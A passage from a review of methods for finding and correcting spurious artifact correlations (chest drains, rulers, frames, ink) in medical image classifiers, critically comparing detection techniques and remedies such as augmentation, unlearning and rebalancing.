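| Implanted hardware, MURA | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Worn joints, MURA | 12% | 8% | 43% |

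Someone looking at 20 images from each pneumothorax cluster would expect to see about three drains in one and 17 in the other, a difference that is hard to miss. In MURA, they would expect to see hardware in about six images from one cluster and five from the other.

The method failed on MURA even though the network did much worse on worn joints than on hardware. If the shares in the table refer to the same images, worn joints were far less common in both selected clusters than in the whole class, so most of them must have been in clusters that the selection rule did not select.

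Even the successful search for drains was easier than a real one, because the researchers already knew what to look for. Without labels, a person would have to work out unaided what the images in a group have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes a related method for medical images, warns that such groups may be "clinically opaque".

### Grouping X-rays by their fine detail

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* against looking for faint cues in a network's internal features. Training teaches a network to ignore variation that doesn't help with its task, so the features may hide the differences that cause its errors. The mammography result shows that features can keep much of this variation, but a clustering algorithm may still miss it because clustering groups images by their largest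 differences.

Halimi and colleagues, from the company AZmed, cluster the images without a network. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall light and shade to fine ones that carry edges and grain. For each level of fineness, they average the strength of the waves in all directions, which gives one curve per image. The distance between two images is 1 minus the correlation between their curves, so it depends on the curves' shapes, not their heights. They use a trained classifier only after clustering, when they calculate its AUC for each cluster.

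Their classifier, trained on CheXpert, had an overall AUC of 0.835 for detecting fluid around the lungs in 1,386 NIH images. Dividing the patients by age or sex, or the images by X-ray direction, gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, with no sign of a serious weakness. But when the images were divided by frequency, the worst group had an AUC of 0.645.

That group pools the images from all clusters with fewer than ten members, so they may have little in common except an unusual curve. Halimi and colleagues don't state its size. If it had 20 images with fluid and 20 without, an AUC of 0.835 could vary by about 0.13 either way by chance. The wider results are more convincing. Across three diagnoses and three datasets from other hospitals, the AUC was lower for the unusual images than for the full test set in seven of nine comparisons. In a separate test with ordinary clusters, the AUC varied more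 between clusters than between random groups of the same size and class mix.

The researchers could not trace the differences to anything obvious in the images or to the patients' characteristics. A hospital could still send X-rays with unusual curves to a radiologist for an extra check, but nobody can add the cue to an annotation scheme without knowing what it is.

### Attribution maps and GEBI

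An attribution map shows how much each pixel contributed to a network's prediction for one image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way to make these maps, starts with the output score and divides it among the features in the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If the map for a melanoma image is strongest over a ruler, the network may be using the ruler.

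Checking thousands of maps takes a long time, so spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) shrinks and clusters them. A person then inspects only the groups that look interesting. Pahde and colleagues recount that SpRAy, applied to ordinary photographs, revealed a network that used photographers' watermarks to recognise horses.

A map shows where the network found evidence, but not what was there. Mikołajczyk and colleagues give the example of an unusual structure at the bottom of a lesion and a ruler at the bottom of the picture. Both produce a bright patch in the same place, so SpRAy could put them in one cluster. Clustering the images alone doesn't help either, because it mostly separates light pictures from dark ones and reveals nothing about the network. Their method, Global Explanations for Bias Identification (GEBI), combines the two:

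1. Choose images from one class and compute an attribution map for each.
2. Increase the contrast of the images and maps to bring out small details.
3. Reduce each image to 10 numbers and each map to 20, using an algorithm that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Join the two lists and cluster the images by all 30 numbers.
5. Ask a person to inspect the clusters and suggest what might be misleading the network.
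6. Test the suggestion by inserting the artifact into other images.

GEBI produced four clusters from skin images in the ISIC Archive. One contained mostly dark lesions with clear borders, and another contained lesions with many visible structures. Dermatologists also consider such features, so these two clusters were not concerning. The third contained mostly images with round or rectangular black frames. The fourth contained mostly light lesions, often with a ruler, a single hair or blue markings.

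The researchers flagged frames and rulers as possible spurious cues, but only the frames had a large effect in their insertion test. An artifact that recurs in a cluster is therefore only a hint of a spurious correlation, as is a high class ratio. The fourth cluster may have formed because its lesions are light, with the rulers there by coincidence.

GEBI's success is also less impressive because frames and rulers were already well known. Mikołajczyk and colleagues tried seven clustering algorithms and kept those that gave the best results, and good results are easier to recognize when the artifacts are familiar. They don't report how many images in the third cluster had frames. GEBI also handles one class at a time, so a cluster of framed images doesn't show that frames are more common in that class. Checking that still requires labels from both classes.

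### From a few examples to many labels

Pahde and colleagues use the network's internal features to find artifacts and to help people label them. They tested their methods on skin images from ISIC 2019, chest X-rays from CheXpert, images of the digestive tract, and electrocardiograms. They also added an artifact of their own to each dataset so that they would know what the methods should find.

For melanoma, they first clustered ordinary attribution maps. This revealed the black circle they had inserted around some lesions, but images with rulers were scattered because rulers appear in many positions. When they instead clustered the contributions of features in a middle layer of the network, the images with rulers formed a group. They also grouped the features by how the network used them. Some of these groups responded to rulers, and one responded to a bluish tint. An annotator working from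 a list of objects would have no reason to record the tint.

Once a person has confirmed an artifact, a few examples are enough to start labelling. A simple classifier learns to separate the internal features of images with the artifact from those without it. The result is a direction in the space of features, called a concept activation vector. The score of any other image is:

s = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + hₘaₘ

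Here a₁ to aₘ are the image's features and h₁ to hₘ are the components of the direction. With two features and a direction of (0.8, −0.6), an image with features (3, 1) scores 1.8 and one with features (1, 2) scores −0.4, so an annotator would check the first image before the second. The annotator corrects the labels of the highest-scoring images, the program recalculates the direction, and the cycle repeats. Schueppert and colleagues used a similar method on mammograms, but trained a separate detector instead of reusing the diagnostic network's features.

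Pahde and colleagues looked at examples from the top-scoring 1% of images labelled as having no ruler in ISIC 2019, or no pacemaker in CheXpert. These images contained the artifact, which the earlier labelling had missed. They don't report the total number of such mistakes, so the finding can't be used to correct a class ratio, but it shows that a network can find clearly visible objects that a person has overlooked.

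The method can also miss artifacts, because it searches for unusual behaviour and an artifact that dominates a class may not look unusual. For this reason, a date stamp that the researchers had deliberately added to the digestive tract images did not stand out clearly. Increased brightness in chest X-rays was hard to see when features were grouped but easy to find by clustering attribution maps, so both searches are needed.

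The choice of network layer also matters, since pacemakers were easy to detect from later layers but not from early ones. The masks that the program drew from the scores matched the black circle's true area poorly because the networks responded mainly to its edge. A person has to check the masks before using them to measure how much of an image an artifact covers.

### Locating cues that people cannot see

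An attribution map is little help if the person looking at it cannot recognise the cue. OSCAR, a 2025 method from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, replaces the viewer's judgement with a comparison of three networks. The first is the diagnostic network under test. The second learns to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The third is a baseline that learns the diagnosis from data in which that attribute is balanced across the classes.

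OSCAR divides every attribution map into regions and ranks them by importance. It then takes each region's median rank over all the test images to give each network one overall ranking. If the diagnostic network uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network. The rankings may also be similar because the same part of the body matters for both tasks, so OSCAR calculates a partial correlation, which removes whatever the baseline ranking can explain.

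The researchers built a strong shortcut into CheXpert. Their training set had 4,975 women with fluid around the lungs and 4,975 men without it, but only 25 images of each opposite combination. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and on how they divided the images. When they added more of the opposite combinations to the training set, the correlation fell towards zero, as it should if OSCAR measures reliance on the shortcut. For Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans, the partial correlation was 0.89.

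The regions responsible were spread widely over the chest. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the cue, but that explanation came from a person, and the method can't confirm it. Their test also overstates significance because it shuffles the regions at random. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, so high correlations occur by chance more often than they do in the shuffled data.

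One of their side results shows that a network can contain information about an attribute without relying on it, which matters for all methods that read a network's internal features. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the biased X-ray network's features with an AUC of 0.924, and from the baseline network's features with an AUC of 0.909, although the baseline did much better on its worst group of patients. The same caution applies to the mammograms and to a concept activation vector that finds rulers.

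OSCAR can locate a cue that people cannot see, but someone must first suspect the attribute and have it recorded for each image. The images must also line up, so that a given region shows roughly the same anatomy in every patient. Chest X-rays line up fairly well, but rulers and ink marks can appear anywhere in a skin image.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the three-way comparison for each image separately. One map shows the regions of the image that support the suspected shortcut, and another shows those that support the proper task. An algorithm then sorts the images into eight recurring patterns, and an image can belong partly to several. For each pattern,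 a person sees the two maps, the ten images that fit it best, and the error rate.

The researchers again created the correlations on purpose. They correlated the label with sex in the chest X-rays and with medical centre in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes. In ISIC 2019, four fifths of the training images of harmless moles came from HAM10000, and four fifths of the melanoma images came from Barcelona.

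The researchers estimated the error rate of each pattern on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk of error. If the patterns did not predict errors, the riskiest 20% of images would contain about 20% of the errors. They also trained several versions of each network and measured how much the selected images overlapped between versions. The overlap expected by chance is also about 20%.

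| Dataset | Network | Errors in riskiest 20% | Overlap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | ViT | 57% | 53% |
| CheXpert | ResNet | 40% | 39% |
| Camelyon17 | ViT | 43% | 32% |
| Camelyon17 | ResNet | 46% | 31% |
| ISIC 2019 | ViT | 40% | 38% |
| ISIC 2019 | ResNet | 32% | 26% |

An auditor who could inspect only a fifth of the images would find two to three times as many errors on CheXpert by checking images chosen by an algorithm as by sampling at random, but at most twice as many on the skin images. On ISIC 2019, two versions of the ResNet shared only about a quarter of their selected images, little more than would be expected by chance.

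The maps were also less reliable for skin images. When the researchers covered the regions that supposedly supported the proper task, the ResNet's accuracy on ISIC 2019 fell by 2.5 percentage points, less than the 3.6 points lost by covering random regions. On CheXpert, the maps made more sense to a person, with the task regions over the lungs and the shortcut regions mostly around the breast shadow or below the lungs.

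A separate network could tell HAM10000 skin images from Barcelona ones with 99% accuracy. Frames may be one reason, because many Barcelona images are uncropped. Resizing may be another. HAM10000 images measure 600 × 450 pixels and Barcelona images 1,024 × 1,024, and the researchers resized both to a square. This squeezes every HAM10000 lesion sideways, a distortion that an annotator looking at the original files would never see.

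Achara and colleagues handle one known attribute at a time. They suggest first using a clustering method to propose attributes, then testing each one. For a visible artifact, an annotator's yes/no labels could serve as the attribute.

### Labels or algorithms?

Most of these algorithms examine one trained network, and their results can change with a different design, or even with a second round of training. Hand labels describe the images, so they remain valid for any network. Several groups have used the chest drain labels for the NIH X-rays to test networks built after the labels were made. Labels can also reveal a correlation before anyone trains a network, or one that the current network ignores but the next may learn as a shortcut.

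An algorithm works better than inspection by eye when a cue is invisible or the annotator has overlooked it, as with the unlabelled rulers and pacemakers. It can also direct attention to the few artifacts that affect predictions, whereas an annotator would spend as much time on harmless ones.

People are better than algorithms at finding small groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist sort 643 hip fractures by type. A network detected 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Their clustering procedure could not have isolated this group because it ignored clusters of 100 images or fewer.

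People can also spot wrong diagnostic labels, as Oakden-Rayner did for emphysema in the NIH X-rays. A search for high-error clusters would miss these mistakes, because a network that repeats them looks accurate.

The mammography experiment suggests an easy way to check whether a list of artifacts is complete. Researchers can remove or mask everything on the list and then train a network to identify the clinic or camera. If the network still succeeds, the images contain other traces of their source that labels for the listed artifacts will not cover. The check requires a record of where each image came from.

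## What can be done once a correlation is found?

Once researchers know that an artifact is linked to a diagnosis, they can change the images, the way they train the classifier, or the way they test it. Most of these remedies work only for artifacts that someone has identified, and some lower accuracy on ordinary images.

A remedy can work and still lower a network's test score. Bissoto and colleagues point out that a network using a shortcut has an unfair advantage on test images with the same correlation, so a network without the shortcut may score lower on them. Remedies therefore need to be tested on images where the shortcut doesn't help.

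### Removing the artifact

Winkler and colleagues, who tested a commercial classifier on images containing ink or rulers, suggest that dermatologists keep both out of photographs. That would not help with existing images, and *Skin Deep Unlearning* calls changing every dermatologist's habits highly unrealistic.

Cropping removes frames easily, but as Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) note, a rectangular crop can cut off part of a lesion that is off centre or very large. Cropping out ink requires an experienced dermatologist to make sure no important part of the image is lost.

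The alternative is inpainting, in which a program replaces the artifact with pixels that match its surroundings. The program needs the artifact's location, and Wegley and colleagues made their masks partly to provide it. They did not test whether classifiers do better on the cleaned images. Hair and rulers share a mask file, so a program that uses those masks unmodified would remove both.

Researchers disagree about how well inpainting works. *Skin Hair dataset* reports that earlier research indicates most programs for analysing dermoscopic images do better once artifacts are removed. Pewton and colleagues are more doubtful, because inpainting can also erase important features and there is no picture of the skin underneath to compare with the result. The hair dataset partly solves the second problem because it consists of ISIC images with artificial hair, so researchers can compare the repaired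 image with the original.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues warn that removing hair or reflections often leaves part of the artifact behind or creates a new one. These traces have the same correlation with the diagnosis as the original artifact. If a program painted over every frame in the balanced sample of 4,001 skin images, repaired borders would appear on 26% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, and a network could learn to use the repairs instead of the frames. One precaution would be to also repair the borders of randomly chosen images without frames, until repairs are equally common in both classes.

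Bissoto and colleagues replace everything outside the lesion with a uniform background, which removes artifacts there even if nobody has labelled them. This also removes any useful information in the surrounding skin, and it leaves hair, gel bubbles and rulers that lie on top of the lesion.

### Adding the artifact at random

Targeted data augmentation takes the opposite approach. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues add the artifact to training images at random, so that it says little about the diagnosis. The method has four steps:

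1. Find a possible spurious correlation by manual data exploration, and confirm with counterfactual bias insertion that it affects a network.
2. Decide how to imitate the artifact. For frames, the researchers used six masks, which they randomly scaled and rotated. For rulers, they copied real ones from other photographs.
3. During training, add the artifact to each image with probability p, whatever the diagnosis.
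4. Test the network on the original test images and on the same images with the artifact added. The researchers used five frames that had not appeared in training.

If a share s of the images in a class already have a frame, the share after step 3 is:

s + p(1 − s)

With p = 0.5, frames would appear on 63% of the malignant images in the balanced sample and 53% of the benign ones. The ratio of the malignant rate to the benign rate would fall from 5.0 to 1.2.

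The researchers tried four values of p and recommend about 0.5. The table compares networks trained with that value to networks trained in the usual way.

| Artifact | Network | Predictions switched | F1, original images | F1, artifact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | DenseNet121 | 1,929 → 50 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.52 → 0.87 |
| Frame | EfficientNet-B2 | 504 → 310 | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.73 |
| Frame | ViT | 5,014 → 161 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.32 → 0.87 |
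| Ruler | DenseNet121 | 142 → 92 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.89 |
| Ruler | EfficientNet-B2 | 173 → 157 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.77 → 0.82 |
| Ruler | ViT | 189 → 37 | 0.89 → 0.80 | 0.87 → 0.80 |

The method worked very well for frames on DenseNet121 and the ViT, which became almost as accurate with a frame as without one. It worked poorly for frames on EfficientNet-B2 and for rulers on the ViT. Both models' predictions switched less often in these cases, but they became less accurate on the original images and no more accurate on those with the artifact. Counting switches isn't enough to detect this, because a model that called every image benign would never switch.

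Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the increase in errors as negligible, which is not true of these two cases. Other values of p helped only EfficientNet-B2. With p = 0.25, it had F1 scores of 0.83 without frames and 0.79 with them, a more reasonable compromise. The F1 score of the ViT trained with rulers stayed at or below 0.80 for every value of p, and its switches rose to 290 at p = 0.75. Small differences between the scores may be due to chance, since the DenseNet121 trained without added artifacts has an F1 score of 0.882 in the frame results and 0.896 in the ruler results.

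The test frames were also pasted, so a network may have learned to ignore pasted frames but not real ones. Pewton and colleagues provide a better check because they tested on 4,124 images with real dark corners. They trained one network on images without dark corners, a second on the same images with plain black corners added, and a third with softer, more realistic corners. Training with added corners improved the results on images with real corners, mainly because the networks correctly classified more of the harmless lesions. All three networks had an accuracy of 0.81 or 0.82 on validation images prepared in the same way as their training images. However, the first network was trained without dark corners, so the experiment shows only that the method can keep an unfamiliar artifact from reducing accuracy. It does not show that the method can break a link already present in the training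 data.

Adding frames also doesn't remove other differences between the classes. If most of the malignant images come from an older dataset, as seems likely for the 4,001 skin images, a network that can no longer use frames may still recognise the dataset by its colours or sharpness.

### Training a network to unlearn the artifact

Unlearning leaves the images as they are and changes the network's internal features. The aim is to keep the features useful for diagnosis while making it impossible to tell from them whether the image contains the artifact. Bissoto and colleagues used a method called Learning Not to Learn:

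1. Train a network in two parts. The first part turns the image into features, and the second uses them to predict the diagnosis.
2. Add a small classifier that predicts from the same features whether the image has the artifact, and train it on the artifact labels.
3. Continue training all the parts, but reverse the artifact classifier's corrections before they reach the first part of the network. The classifier keeps trying to find the artifact, while the features change to make that harder.

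In simplified form, the first part of the network tries to minimise:

diagnosis error − λ × artifact error

The number λ sets how strongly the network avoids information about the artifact. If λ is too small, the artifact remains easy to detect, and if λ is too large, the network may also lose features it needs for the diagnosis.

Bissoto and colleagues added seven such classifiers, one for each artifact they had labelled. To test the result, they built "trap sets", in which the artifacts are strongly correlated with the diagnosis in the training images and have the opposite correlation in the test images. For example, if rulers mostly appear with malignant lesions in training, they mostly appear with benign ones in the test. A network that relies on rulers will then often rank benign lesions as more likely to be malignant than the malignant ones, which can push its AUC below 0.5. They also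 tested the networks on dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs from the Atlas.

| Network | Remedy | AUC, trap test | AUC, Atlas dermoscopic | AUC, Atlas photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18 | Uniform background | 0.624 | 0.705 | Not tested |
| ResNet18 | Unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inceptionv4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inceptionv4 | Uniform background | 0.558 | 0.724 | Not tested |
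| ResNet152 | Unlearning | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

Unlearning improved ResNet18 on all three tests, but its results on the trap test were still close to guessing. Using a uniform background gave better results on that test and slightly worse results on the Atlas. For the larger networks, the effect of unlearning is unclear because the researchers compared two different designs. They also tried a larger training set with artifact labels made by software, more complex artifact classifiers, and splitting the network at a different point, none of which helped. They concluded that methods for removing bias were not ready for skin lesion networks.

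In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that removing seven artifacts at once doesn't show which of the seven classifiers helped and which did harm. They treated ink and rulers separately. To link ink strongly with melanoma, they removed benign images with ink from their training data and added many altered copies of malignant images with ink. They did much the same for rulers. They then tested the networks on the 130 lesions that Winkler and colleagues had photographed with and without ink. For the ruler test, they pasted rulers onto the unmarked photographs.

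They compared Learning Not to Learn with a method called Turning a Blind Eye, which changes the features until the artifact classifier gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. They also tried combining the two. The table gives the mean AUC over six training runs.

| Method | Without ink | With ink | Without ruler | With ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
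| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Every method reduced the harm from both artifacts and made little difference to images without them. None removed it completely, and the best method differed between ink and rulers.

These results are more encouraging than those from the trap sets, but the test was easier. In each test with an artifact, every lesion had it. A network that raised the score of every inked lesion by the same amount would still rank them in the same order, so its AUC would not fall. A trap set mixes benign lesions that have the artifact with malignant ones that don't, so the same increase would cause many mistakes. The estimates are also uncertain, because only 23 of the 130 lesions were melanomas.

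Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried to stop a network from using information about which camera took each picture. They used image dimensions as a stand-in for the camera, so they didn't have to label cameras by hand. With one network design, the method Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.857 on Asan, a collection of ordinary photographs, but made almost no difference on the Atlas dermoscopic images (0.819 and 0.817). Another method, Learning Not to Learn, lowered the same network's AUC on four of the five test sets.

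Unlearning a visible artifact requires a label for every training image, which is its main practical drawback. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used 35,574 images. At 15 seconds each, labelling one artifact in all of them by hand would take about 148 hours. For ink marks, however, software found the marks first and people only checked them.

### Is rebalancing enough?

A simpler remedy is to change how often each kind of image appears in training. In the balanced skin sample, 521 malignant images and 104 benign ones have frames. Showing each framed benign image about 6.4 times as often would make frames equally common in both classes, but the network may memorise those 104 images. Researchers could instead discard 440 of the framed malignant images, but they would lose more than a fifth of all the malignant images.

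*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared rebalancing with several methods that act on a network's features. One medical task was to find fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was to find drusen (deposits beneath the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut. The shortcut matched the correct label in 95% of the training images.

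One of the methods reverses corrections, as Learning Not to Learn does. The others divide the features into one set for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and train the network to make the two sets unrelated. They measure the relationship in different ways, for example with distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships. The researchers tested each network on images in which the shortcut was unrelated to the diagnosis (balanced) and on images in which it indicated the wrong diagnosis 95% of the time (inverted).

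| Method | AUC, X-rays, balanced | AUC, X-rays, inverted | AUC, eye scans, balanced | AUC, eye scans, inverted | Minutes to train on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Reversed corrections | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 3 |
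| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 52 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing did almost as well as the best methods and was the fastest to train. On the eye scans, combining it with distance correlation gave a clear improvement. Rebalancing seems a sensible first choice for anyone with artifact labels, because it requires no change to the images or the network.

However, rebalancing left more information about the shortcut in the network than the combined method did. A simple program could identify the patient's sex from the features meant for the X-ray diagnosis 67% of the time after rebalancing and 54% after the combined method, compared with 50% by guessing. A network can contain such information without using it, but may be more likely to misuse it on new kinds of images.

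Neither shortcut was a hand-labelled artifact, and a 95% link is very strong. The remedies often made less difference when the link was weaker. On the eye scans, they clearly helped only when about 90% or more of the training images with the noise pattern also showed drusen, though on the X-rays several methods helped at 70% to 85%. In the balanced skin sample, 83% of the framed images are malignant, so it is hard to predict from this benchmark how much applying these remedies to frames would help.

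Müller and Berens also warn that a network may use another shortcut when one stops working. They cite a collection of chest X-rays in which almost all the COVID-19 cases came from one source and the other images came from different hospitals. Text, border patterns and markers for the left or right side could each reveal the source, so correcting only one would have left the others.

### Adding synthetic images

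Researchers who have too few malignant images sometimes generate more with a generative adversarial network (GAN). It consists of two networks that train together, one producing images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. For *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, the researchers made one GAN for both classes and a separate GAN for each class. They then labelled the artifacts in 1,000 images of each kind:

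| Artifact | Real, benign | Real, malignant | One GAN, benign | One GAN, malignant | Separate GANs, benign | Separate GANs, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 57 | 251 | 84 | 365 | 78 | 381 |
| Ruler | 211 | 287 | 186 | 110 | 94 | 41 |
| Short hair | 45 | 51 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| None | 269 | 141 | 352 | 328 | 412 | 289 |

Frames were more common in the generated images than in the real ones, for both classes. The ratio between the classes hardly changed (4.4 in the real images, 4.3 and 4.9 in the generated ones), but the gap grew from 19 percentage points to 28 and 30. The frames also differed more in appearance between the classes, because those on generated benign lesions were almost invisible. Rulers went from being more common in malignant images to being more common in benign ones. Short hair almost disappeared, and dust, paper and dates never appeared. Pen marks appeared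 only on benign lesions, the opposite of what doctors' use of them would suggest.

The effect on classifiers depended on the GAN. When the researchers inserted frames into the test images, a classifier trained only on real images switched an average of 129 predictions. Adding 15,000 generated malignant images to the real training images raised this to 223 when they came from the joint GAN and lowered it to 59 when they came from the separate GAN. The median fell only from 77 to 51, so much of the improvement came from one or two of the five test frames. Of the ways the researchers tried to mix real and generated images, this was the only one that didn't make the bias worse.

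Adding generated images to only the malignant class can create another spurious correlation. If the images contain any trace of the program that made them, that trace will appear only in malignant images. Testing on real images would not reveal the problem directly, because they don't contain the trace.

### Testing with and without the artifact

People who can't retrain a classifier, such as a hospital that has bought one, can also use artifact labels to build a test set in which the artifact is equally common in both classes. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes such test sets for CheXpert and ISIC images, with noise or small squares added as artifacts. The artifacts were correlated with the diagnosis in the training images but balanced in the validation and test images. Balancing the validation images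 matters because developers use them to choose the final version of a network and could otherwise choose the one that exploits the artifact best.

With real artifacts, the rarest combination of artifact and diagnosis limits the size of a balanced set. The 4,001 skin images contain only 104 framed benign lesions, so four equal groups would total 416 images. Researchers can keep all the images by weighting each group equally when they calculate the results.

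A single score on a balanced set can fail to reveal a shortcut. In Müller and Berens's X-ray test, the network without a remedy had an AUC of 0.79 on both the original and the balanced images, and its failure was visible only on the inverted set, where the AUC was 0.46. AUC is calculated by comparing diseased patients with healthy ones in pairs. In a balanced set, half of these pairs have the same sex, and the shortcut makes a quarter easier to rank correctly and a quarter harder, so the gains and losses partly cancel out.

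Reporting results separately for images with and without the artifact makes such failures easier to see, but AUC alone is not enough. In Winkler and colleagues' ink test, the AUC fell only slightly while false alarms more than tripled. Reports should therefore give sensitivity and specificity for each group at the threshold doctors will use.

Small groups make these figures uncertain. A random fifth of ISIC 2020 would contain about 117 melanomas. If 26% of them had frames, the group with frames would contain about 30, and a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. If only 5% had frames, the group would contain about six.

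Oakden-Rayner recommends that anyone who releases a large dataset also release a smaller test set that experts have labelled by looking at the images. Otherwise, as with emphysema in the NIH X-rays, a network that repeats the labelling errors will look accurate. The MURA team provided such a set, with 207 cases labelled by the majority vote of three radiologists, but didn't report results for subgroups. For the NIH chest X-rays, another team made its own expert labels for testing but didn't release them.

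### Publishing the labels with the dataset

Oakden-Rayner argues that the people who build a dataset should inspect it and publish what they find. They know how they collected the images and have medical experts at hand, while many later users are engineers who may not suspect a problem. Checking a small sample once takes little effort compared with building the dataset and saves every other group from repeating the work.

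Researchers who did not make a dataset often find its artifacts years later and publish labels for them separately, as Buler and colleagues did for the 2018 ISIC images. People who download the original dataset may never learn of these labels. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of CheXpert, which was released without the recommended document describing its contents and limits. Some of its makers later helped write one, but the dataset's page does not link to it.

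Their review *In the Picture* proposes a "living review" that researchers would keep updating as they learn more about public datasets. It would include a main paper, a separate document with a permanent identifier for each dataset, and a searchable database that links datasets to later findings. A first version of the database links 16 datasets of skin images and chest X-rays to 24 later additions, including new annotations, evidence of shortcuts and datasets made from older ones. Someone planning to train a pneumothorax classifier could look up the NIH collection and learn about the chest drains before starting.

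The project depends on researchers contributing their findings, and so far nobody is responsible for checking their accuracy. Anyone who uses artifact labels from the database should therefore first read the annotation scheme and check a sample of the images.
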